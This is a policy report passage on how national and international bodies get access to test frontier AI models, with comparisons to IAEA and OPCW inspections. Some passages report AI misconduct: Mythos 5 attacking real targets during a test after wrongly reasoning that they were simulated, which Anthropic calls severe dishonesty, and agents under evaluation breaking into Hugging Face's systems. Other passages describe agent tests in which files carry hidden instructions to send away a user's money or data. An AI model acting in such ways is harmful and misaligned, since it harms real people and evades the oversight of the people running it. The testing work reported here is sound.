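
The European Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 on 10 September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). By then Mythos 5.1 had replaced Mythos 5 as Anthropic's most capable model. An agency that gets access this late can learn how a model affects its own defences, but the developer has already made the main decisions about safeguards. The EU's AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model on the European market. That power does not clearly cover models not yet offered in Europe.

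Location matters less for using a restricted model than for testing one before launch. In early June, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders included about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Unlike a customer, such as a Frankfurt bank looking for holes in its own software, a government tester wants versions that no customer gets, and wants them while the developer is busy preparing a launch.

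Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, Alphabet, so it has no single home country. British law applies to its offices and staff, while the US government can put pressure on its owner. Politico's story named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher's account of the reversal includes Google DeepMind's models. If Butcher's account is right, AISI lost early access to models from a company based in the same city, and an international body could not secure access just by persuading a developer to move nearby.

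### Why some testers get in

Location explains little of AISI's record before September 2026. The most detailed public accounts of its work on unreleased models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco. Google did give AISI early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025, but if legal power over a developer were essential, AISI would have had far better access to Google DeepMind, in London, than to the other two companies.

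Location explains much more of what happened in September. AISI had the same budget and clearances, and most of the same staff, as in July, when it was testing Opus 5. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that comparable organisations in the United States did have access. Anthropic let METR, a Californian non-profit with no legal powers or government backing, use Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release. It also answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with a member of its staff. The comparison with AISI is imperfect because METR was studying whether the model could automate AI research, which is less sensitive than hacking. But METR's access does show that a tester can use an unreleased model without having a state's legal powers or classified information.

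Money cannot be the main explanation for access, because CAISI has far less funding than AISI and gets at least as much access. But money may help a foreign institute make up for being outside the developers' home country. AISI could afford a large team of expert attackers, whose free help gave developers a reason to deal with a second government.

Being a US ally cannot explain why AISI stands out either, since Canada, France, Japan and South Korea are also allies. But it may still be a minimum requirement for access. OpenAI described its work with the institutes as cooperation with allied governments, and the White House spoke of securing American systems before sharing models with "partners". China's testers were presumably not being considered for the same access.

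Personal ties are hard to separate from skill, because AISI's recruits from the developers brought both contacts and knowledge of how the models work. Contacts at the developers were of little use in September, when the obstacle was in the White House. If Butcher is right about Narayan's lobbying, the contacts that mattered then were between governments.

Speed also limits who can take part. Suppose a developer offers a model to testers d days before release, and its home government keeps the model to itself for the first r days. A foreign tester then gets:

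max(0, d − r)

A rule that Americans test first can have the same effect as a ban on foreign testing. If the developer allows 30 days for testing before release and the American review takes 17, the foreign tester has 13 days left. If the developer allows only 14 days, the foreign tester has no time before release, even though nobody has refused it access. An international body would lose more time if its members had to approve each test, so it would need standing permission to start within a day or two.

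The most plausible explanation is that AISI gained access because it was useful to developers and kept it for as long as the US government did not object. A well-funded international body could become useful in the same way within a few years. It might also save developers trouble, because one round of testing could replace a dozen. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, complained in 2024 that AI companies could not satisfy separate testers in every country. But AISI's record contains little evidence about how to win the US government's consent.

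### What one interruption can show

The episode shows that a home government can interrupt a foreign institute's access with only a request to the companies, without a law or an order. The companies did not object, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper article citing Politico. After the June directive, a company had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order, because there is no document for a court to review.

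The reversal is harder to interpret. Britain may have had leverage, since the two countries share a great deal of intelligence and American officials may not have wanted to quarrel with a close partner over a few weeks' delay. But the White House had asked developers to wait only until American agencies finished their tests, so the request might have lapsed without any lobbying. The administration's attitude to AI safety was also changing. On 9 October, two days before *The Telegraph*'s story, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately explained the reversal to Reuters.

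A single case is not enough to tell these causes apart. A second interruption would make it easier, especially if it affected several countries and some regained access sooner than others. If Britain regained access first each time, leverage or trust would be the likely reason. If every country got it back on the day the American review ended, lobbying probably made no difference.

An international body would have to rely on its members' leaders to call the White House. Together, its members could offer or withhold more than Britain can alone, including access to the European market. But they would first have to agree, and the United States might be a member with a vote. American officials might also be more suspicious of the body than of an ally. The same Коммерсантъ article reports that Trump has said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

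Pooling access would affect members differently. Singapore or Canada might gain a share in tests that it could not arrange alone. Britain already has access through AISI's separate agreements and could lose by relying on a shared arrangement, because a White House that objected to one member could cut off the whole body. Britain would therefore have a reason to keep those agreements even if it helped to found an international body. Other members might then suspect that Britain was getting the best information first.

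### Does closeness make testers less frank?

So far, access has looked like an advantage. It can also make a tester dependent on the people who grant it. AISI's staff, for example, must consider what a harsh report might cost them. A tester has reason to soften a finding when:

q × V > B

Here B is what the tester gains by publishing the finding frankly, V is the value of future access, and q is how much frankness raises the chance of losing that access. AISI's V is large because testing unreleased models is central to its work. A body that never gets early access has none to lose, so it can publish its findings frankly.

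The timing of AISI's exclusion could suggest that q is large. AISI published its account of Mythos 5's misbehaviour on 4 August, and Anthropic released the next Mythos model without AISI's tests four weeks later. But Anthropic did not link the two events, and the White House's request could also explain the exclusion. The August report embarrassed AISI too, so Anthropic had less reason to see it as an attack.

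AISI's behaviour after the reversal is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. On 23 October, 12 days after the reported return of access, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published a critical study for the institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They had recreated the July test in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They warn other testers not to excuse bad behaviour merely because a model has reasoned that its surroundings are fake.

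Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model, and that these affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Since the company published this criticism of its own model, it is not obviously punishing a tester for similar criticism.

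This evidence has limits. The public had known about the incident since August, so silence in October would have looked odd. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest model, and criticism of an old model harms a developer less than criticism of one it is about to sell. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar problems in other companies' models, so the blame did not fall on Anthropic alone. A harder test would be a serious finding, shortly before a launch, that only AISI and the developer knew about. If AISI had ever softened such a finding, outsiders would probably not know.

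METR's work on Mythos 5.1 is a similar case. In a statement that Anthropic printed in its system card, METR said it suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model sped up their work. METR depended on Anthropic for access, yet disagreed with it publicly. However, the correction made the technology look less powerful, and so less dangerous, and a developer can tolerate that more easily than a correction that makes its technology look more dangerous.

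British officials do not seem to have regained access by avoiding criticism of AI companies. According to Butcher, Narayan was due to give a speech the day after the reported reversal, warning that leading AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told *The Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. But Irving had already left the institute, so his comment is weak evidence of how freely its current staff can speak.

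CAISI is closer to the developers than AISI is, but it depends on its own government, which ordered it to stop publishing safety reports. AISI kept publishing during the same period. An international body would be less vulnerable than CAISI to such an order.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a research institute in Norway, examined the safety documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without testing either model. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the document with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent the companies were and whether outsiders could verify what they had written. This work can be done from a distance, and nobody could take away the access it requires, because the documents are public.

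A body that only reads a developer's documents can learn what the developer included and notice that something is missing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, leaves out many of the company's early indicators of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR also relied on one source about Mythos 5.1 that it could not disclose. A distant body could object to these gaps more freely than METR or AISI could, but it could not get the missing information.

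Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could act as an "honest broker" on technical questions because neither of the two AI superpowers created it. The events of September weaken their case, because if one side can shut a broker out with a request, the other side will see it as less independent. An international body with the same voluntary access would have the same problem, but it could reduce it by publishing a list of the models it had requested and not received. Developers and governments would then have to justify excluding it, and people would be less likely to mistake an untested model for one that had passed.

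## What has joint testing and assessment across borders shown so far?

Using AISI's or CAISI's record to predict what an international body could do requires guessing how each institute would have done without its own government. Projects that already cross borders involve less guesswork. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network whose members test models together, and two international groups of scientists have published assessments of AI's risks.

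### The Network and its members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although India has an institute.

The Network is a group of national bodies with no treaty or staff of its own, so each member decides what to contribute and finds the people to do the work. Its record shows how well national institutes cooperate, which is not quite the same as how well an independent international staff would work.

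In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their mandate also changed to focus on how to measure AI systems well, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and the Trump administration may have found it easier to stay in a network that did the same.

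The United States is still a member of the Network, but no American institute appears among the participants in either of the joint tests that the Network ran in 2025. No rule required the Americans to take part, and the other nine members went ahead without them. CAISI did host the San Diego meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits it with founding the Network. In the same announcement, NIST wrote that CAISI takes part in the Network to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests".

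### Three joint exercises

The Network has published the results of three joint testing exercises. The last had two separate parts.

| Exercise | Models tested | Test material | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic methods, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the tests |
| Safeguards in different languages, February 2025 | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts, in ten languages including English | Every member except the United States |
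| AI agents: fraud and leaks of sensitive information, July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model | About 1,500 tasks in nine languages | Singapore led, with contributions from six other members |
| AI agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two open-source models | Two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode | Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them |

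The 2024 pilot was the simplest exercise and may have been the most useful. One of its benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems that were already too easy to tell good models apart. The three teams used it anyway to find out whether three governments testing the same model would get the same result.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's team measured a model's accuracy at 89.9% and the American team measured it at 96.4%. The gap was 13 times the American team's stated margin of error. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to pick out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

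On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the prompt, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain, though no team had made a mistake. If a treaty had imposed extra rules on any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have triggered them. States would have to agree on how to run a test before they could agree on what score should cause concern.

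The pilot also found that Llama did much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The February 2025 exercise tested whether models' safeguards are also weaker in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Participants translated harmful requests about subjects such as violent crime and privacy, then had an AI model and human reviewers judge the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports separately on nine languages besides English, including Cantonese and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge varied with the language and the type of harm.

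### Testing agents in nine languages

By July 2025, the members had moved on to testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of test. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send somebody the user's money or private data. The remaining tasks were vague or carried an unnoticed risk. For example, an agent might have to email one of several people with the same name, and could pass by asking which one the user meant.

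The tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent "sent" it. This made the test less realistic but kept it from harming anyone. AISI could not say that its test on the live internet a year later was harmless.

Singapore ran the main tests, and other members took on the work that suited them best. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, France supplied others from an existing benchmark, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English annotations. Native speakers in several countries translated the material and judged the answers. A testing agency based in one capital would struggle to hire all of these people, so a wide membership helps with this kind of work.

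Neither agent did well. According to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the closed model's best pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the open-weight model's was about 35%. The average in English was around 40%, slightly better than in other languages, though not for every model or type of task. In the earlier exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the best rates reached about 99%.

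The sources that Seah and colleagues list add up to only 158 English tasks, and most of the 1,500 are translations of those. A pass rate of 40% on 158 tasks has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because on the vague tasks an agent failed if it could not work the tools, even if it did nothing dangerous.

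The exercise produced clearer evidence about automated judges, the AI models that testers increasingly use to grade other models because people cannot read thousands of transcripts quickly. The two judges disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient. If every disagreement had been a case of leniency, an agent that people passed 40% of the time would have scored 63% with the better judge. The true disagreement may be larger, because the human reviewers could see the judges' verdicts before giving their own.

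The hacking tests were mainly about how the testers' choices affected the results. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. One model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. The agents also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so a government that saw only the final scores might have underestimated the models.

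The published accounts of the three exercises do not mention any unreleased model or secret test material. The questions came mostly from public benchmarks, and the members wrote or translated the rest. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) notes that the participants were trying to improve methods rather than rank models. The exercises are therefore good evidence that an international team could run and compare tests on models that anyone can use, but they do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would give such a team a model before launch.

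### What the members have agreed

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement and five open questions that the Network published in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluators should decide beforehand what they are testing for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that evaluators should check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. Few scientists would object to these points, but the 2024 pilot had shown that competent teams can easily get different results when they have not agreed on the details.

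Members had not settled what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much to reveal about tests for dangerous abilities, or how best to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report form should be and whether every test needs a theory of how what it measures could cause harm.

The Network finished its first detailed guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July, 20 months after its launch. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) explains how to choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full ability and find errors in the test. Its advice to compare an automated judge's scores with human judgements on a representative sample reflects the problem with lenient judges. The guidance builds on a NIST document, so the United States has influenced the Network's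 methods even though it missed two of the three exercises.

The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. The omitted work includes nearly everything that OpenAI and Anthropic credited with improving their products. The scope is narrow because the members wrote the guidance partly for new evaluators, who will probably start with automated tests. As a result, however, the members' most detailed agreement covers the work that depends least on national advantages.

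Individual members have since written essays that try to answer some of the open questions. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask which results would change a decision, then start with quick tests and go deeper only if these find something. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network will next work on further guidance, especially for agents. These essays give the members' own views, so they do not show that the Network can agree on anything more contentious.

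### The UN's scientific panel

A panel that reviews existing research needs even less access than the Network. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Six months later, it appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

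The consensus had broken down by then, and the United States insisted on a recorded vote, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said helped to manage a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also records that China wanted the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own abilities, and that Britain asked the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

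The United States voted against the panel, but two of the 40 members are American. Two others are from China, and all members serve as individuals rather than as their governments' representatives. A panel can therefore include experts from a country that opposes it.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed and a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Guterres described it as "independent science, drawn from every region", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The experts worked this quickly partly because no member had to endorse every point, though they affirmed a "broad consensus" on the findings.

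The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. The panel cannot inspect these systems either. For example, it cites a blog post by Mozilla about using Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find flaws in its Firefox browser, whereas AISI could test the model itself.

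In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a shorter brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It covers an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside a laboratory. It added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

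Critics have mostly objected to how the panel assigns responsibility. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the July report defines AI without mentioning the people who build it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the September brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Their argument is only partly right, because the panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, though it considered the agents' behaviour a graver concern. Tucker et al. also criticise the panel as opaque, a problem Britain had anticipated in its February request.

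Outsiders can at least compare the panel's conclusions with the public research it cites, which they cannot do with most of CAISI's evaluations. But the panel would have trouble settling a dispute about what happened inside a company, because it has no right to demand a developer's records. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it avoids many of the secrets that would make a testing agency's work difficult.

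### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also leads the International AI Safety Report, an older project that grew out of the AI summit Britain hosted in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The UK government says that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD named representatives to an advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The experts summarise evidence and make no policy recommendations.

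*Time* magazine reported that the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition of the Safety Report but declined to back the final version, though it had backed the first edition. China was among the supporters. The American objection to the UN panel, which was about the UN's competence, cannot explain this refusal, since the UN does not run the Safety Report. Staying outside the UN might therefore not be enough for an international body to win American support.

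The project's international group of scientists also relies on a national institute for much of its administration, because AISI provides the secretariat. A permanent body would have to pay for that work itself or accept a similar dependence on one member.

The writers had no access to confidential data. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, and reviewers can correct mistakes without revealing confidential data. But the writers could not have included any serious flaw that a developer or institute had found and kept quiet.

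Even so, a summary of public research can influence what testers do. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, draws on the 2026 edition to argue that current evaluations fall short. The experts could identify that problem without access to new models, but solving it will require such access.

Together, the Safety Report and the UN panel are strong evidence that scientists from rival countries can agree on a useful account of AI's risks. The scientists did this without legal power over developers, security clearances or early access to models. Their work is only as current and complete as the research that companies, institutes and universities chose to publish.

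### Could the institutes share more?

The Network's members could learn more if those with access to unreleased models shared their findings with the others. Thurnherr proposes sorting information into three tiers based on whether sharing it would expose a company's secrets and whether a leak would help criminals or competitors.

If the answer to both questions is no, AISI and CAISI should share the information by default. This tier includes evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. If either answer is yes, they should keep the information from the Network. This covers unreleased models and detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers. The middle tier, which needs a decision each time, includes detailed test methods, forecasts of future models' abilities, and the results of pre-release tests once the model is on sale.

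In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute recommends telling the public as much as is safe, giving more to trusted bodies and reserving some details for the developer. It counts the Network's members among the trusted bodies and suggests that evaluators could securely send them even methods for breaking a model's safeguards. Thurnherr is more cautious about sharing detailed methods. This may be because Thurnherr was considering the interests of the British and American institutes, which would be giving away most of the information, while Canada would mostly be receiving it.

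Developers might respond to wider sharing by telling AISI and CAISI less. A leak from any of the other eight members could make developers regret their voluntary agreements. The Network has no treaty that would let it punish a member for a leak. It could stop sending that member information, but only after the leak had happened.

Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture", in which every institute uses the same methods and makes the same mistakes. In the 2024 pilot, by contrast, the three teams discovered the errors in their mathematics scores because they had set up the test separately and got different results. If Singapore had copied the American code, the teams would have agreed at once and learned much less about how fragile the scores were. Members should therefore share their methods but sometimes test the same model independently before comparing results.

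A cautious next step would be for AISI or CAISI, with the developer's consent, to share its pre-launch findings on one model already on sale with a few other members of the Network. The developer would have had time to fix the worst flaws, so a leak would do less harm than one before release. The members would first need written confidentiality rules and, if the model were American, probably the US government's approval. If they kept the findings secret and the developer agreed to do it again, the Network would have its first evidence that a wider group can handle sensitive results, though not that the group could be trusted with the model itself.

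## What could a treaty body do that a national institute cannot?

No national AI institute has a right to enter a developer's laboratory, and neither does the Network or the UN panel. Their records therefore contain no evidence about how useful such a right would be. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have had rights of entry for decades, with mixed results.

### Inspections inside rival states

The IAEA's system for checking civil nuclear material, called safeguards, resembles a financial audit. A state declares what material it has, where it keeps it and how its nuclear plants work. Each plant then records everything that enters and leaves, and the agency calculates:

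missing material = opening stock + material received − material sent away − closing stock

A plant's records and its measured stock of nuclear material rarely match exactly, because measurements are imperfect, so inspectors must judge whether a gap is too large to be an error. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, measure the stock, and install tamper-proof seals and cameras. On routine inspections they can visit only the "strategic points" through which material should pass, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. If a state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere.

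An audit of declared material can miss whatever a state leaves out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed regular inspections while secretly working on nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state may accept or decline. It gives inspectors access to everything from uranium mines to waste sites. They can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take samples in places the state has not declared, to look for the traces that nuclear work leaves in dust and soil.

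IAEA figures for 2024 show how far states have accepted these rights. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, but in another 61 it could conclude this only for declared material.

The eight states without comprehensive safeguards agreements have the most for inspectors to examine. Five are the nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States, Russia and China, and they choose which civil sites to offer for inspection. The other three, India, Pakistan and Israel, have placed civil facilities under safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association. An AI treaty built the same way would require inspections everywhere except the United States and China, and it would achieve very little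 while those two countries have most of the leading developers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it has the same rules for every member. Inspectors from the OPCW, the body that implements the convention, watched Russia and the United States destroy their declared chemical weapons, which the United States finished doing in July 2023. Rivals can sometimes inspect each other without an international body, as these two countries did with their missiles under a 1991 treaty. But most other countries could not have sent their own inspectors to watch the chemical weapons being destroyed, and the OPCW could report to all of them.

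On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. *Article IX* lets any member demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's director-general must warn the host at least 12 hours before the team arrives. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it thinks the request is frivolous or abusive. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets, but it can't veto the visit.

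### When a state refuses

No member had demanded a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the early years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. A government may hesitate because an inspection that found nothing would appear to clear the accused state, and because that state could demand an inspection in return.

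OPCW members have preferred to ask for specially arranged missions, in places including Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation on their own initiative, as its director-general reminded members (OPCW, 2025). An AI treaty could give its inspectors the right to do so. Otherwise a government would have to make each accusation, and might not want to accuse a trading partner.

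Practical obstacles can also weaken a right of entry. By the end of May 2025, 20 of the convention's 193 members had given the OPCW no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 51 had not named a point of entry for inspection teams. States can reject individual inspectors too. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there, as its safeguards agreement allowed.

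Iran has since gone much further. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law putting conditions on its cooperation with the IAEA, and the United States objected (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). But a new war began in February 2026, and a year after that partial return, the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

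The agency has not verified Iran's most highly enriched uranium since the bombing, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. Before the war it counted 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which its head, Rafael Grossi, said could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran had also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks started, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has also asked the agency to protect its information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for tips about the programme.

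This is an extreme case, because two states bombed the sites that inspectors had a treaty right to visit. Still, it shows that a state willing to bear the consequences can keep inspectors out for well over a year.

The legal right of access has still had some value. When AISI lost access to new models in September 2026, nobody had broken a legal obligation to it. Grossi, by contrast, could tell the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board. Other governments also know what the inspectors last counted and when they lost track of it. An AI treaty could create a similar public record of refusals, but it would need members willing to impose penalties on whoever refused.

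### A finding against a powerful member

An international body can also contradict the governments that support it, as the IAEA did on 7 March 2003 when it concluded that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. Its staff had compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government, and outside experts agreed.

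Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, undermined another part of the case against Iraq in the same report to the Security Council, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Some governments suspected that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Inspectors traced the tubes' unusually precise specifications to measurements that Iraqi engineers had taken from imported rockets before 1987, and concluded that Iraq had probably wanted the tubes for rockets, as it claimed. By the time of the report, they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

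ElBaradei said only that "a number of States" had provided the Niger documents. A secret American note written four days later, since released as the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), recorded that the United States had expressed doubts about the documents when it handed them over. The CIA did not dispute the IAEA's finding. American analysts had therefore been sceptical too, but ElBaradei could report it publicly while their government was preparing for war.

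The finding did not stop the invasion, and the agency had to suspend its work. VOA reported that in April ElBaradei was still asking to send inspectors back. American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA had no power over the United States, but its finding gave governments that opposed the war a reason other than their own suspicions.

A dispute about AI might develop in a similar way. Suppose CAISI announced that a Chinese model could help attackers disable power stations, and the Chinese developer denied it. Brazil or Indonesia would have little reason to trust either side. If an international body had tested both the Chinese model and an American one under the same conditions, its opinion would be more useful to them. The body would need good access to both models even if it had a reputation for fairness, just as the IAEA needed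 Niger's letters and Iraq's engineering records.

### A mandate that is hard to change

NIST records that Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. Its mission became more commercial and nationalist. The centre would be industry's main contact in government, look for dangers in foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

Much of the technical work survived, including the testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lutnick's decision is therefore better evidence that a minister can quickly change an institute's purpose than that doing so ruins its testing.

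The IAEA is harder to redirect than a national institute because changing its founding statute requires a two-thirds vote at its annual conference and then ratification by two-thirds of its members. In 1999 the conference approved a larger governing board, but too few members have ratified the change for it to take effect. These rules protect the agency's mandate from a hostile minister, but they can also make mistakes in the mandate hard to correct.

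Treaties can put technical details in annexes that are easier to amend than the main text, but amending them still takes time. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, OPCW members agreed to add the family of nerve agents involved to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. In about two years, the Anthropic models that AISI worked on before release went from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ones that could break into simulated company networks on their own. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities in an AI treaty would probably soon be out of date.

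Members can leave a body even when its mandate is secure. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO lost its largest contributor and cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of December 2026. In January 2026, Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

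The IAEA and the OPCW were not on that list. The United States may value them because they mostly inspect other countries, and it is using the IAEA's board to press Iran. An AI inspectorate would have to do much of its work in California. If the United States left the World Health Organization, the organisation could still fight malaria in Africa, but if it left an AI body, that body could no longer inspect OpenAI or Anthropic.

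### Who controls an independent body?

CAISI is supposed to both assess American AI companies and promote American interests, whereas an international body would have no national industry to promote. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that other countries will distrust a verifier from a country with leading developers, because it could go easy on its own companies or use inspections to spy on their rivals. Australia has no leading developers, but the commentary concedes that its alliance with the United States would keep China from seeing it as neutral. An international body with staff from many countries might seem more neutral.

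Companies can still influence international organisations through their governments. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found business representatives in nearly a third of the national delegations at an environmental meeting of the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping. The big AI developers are richer than most shipping companies, and several governments depend on their investment.

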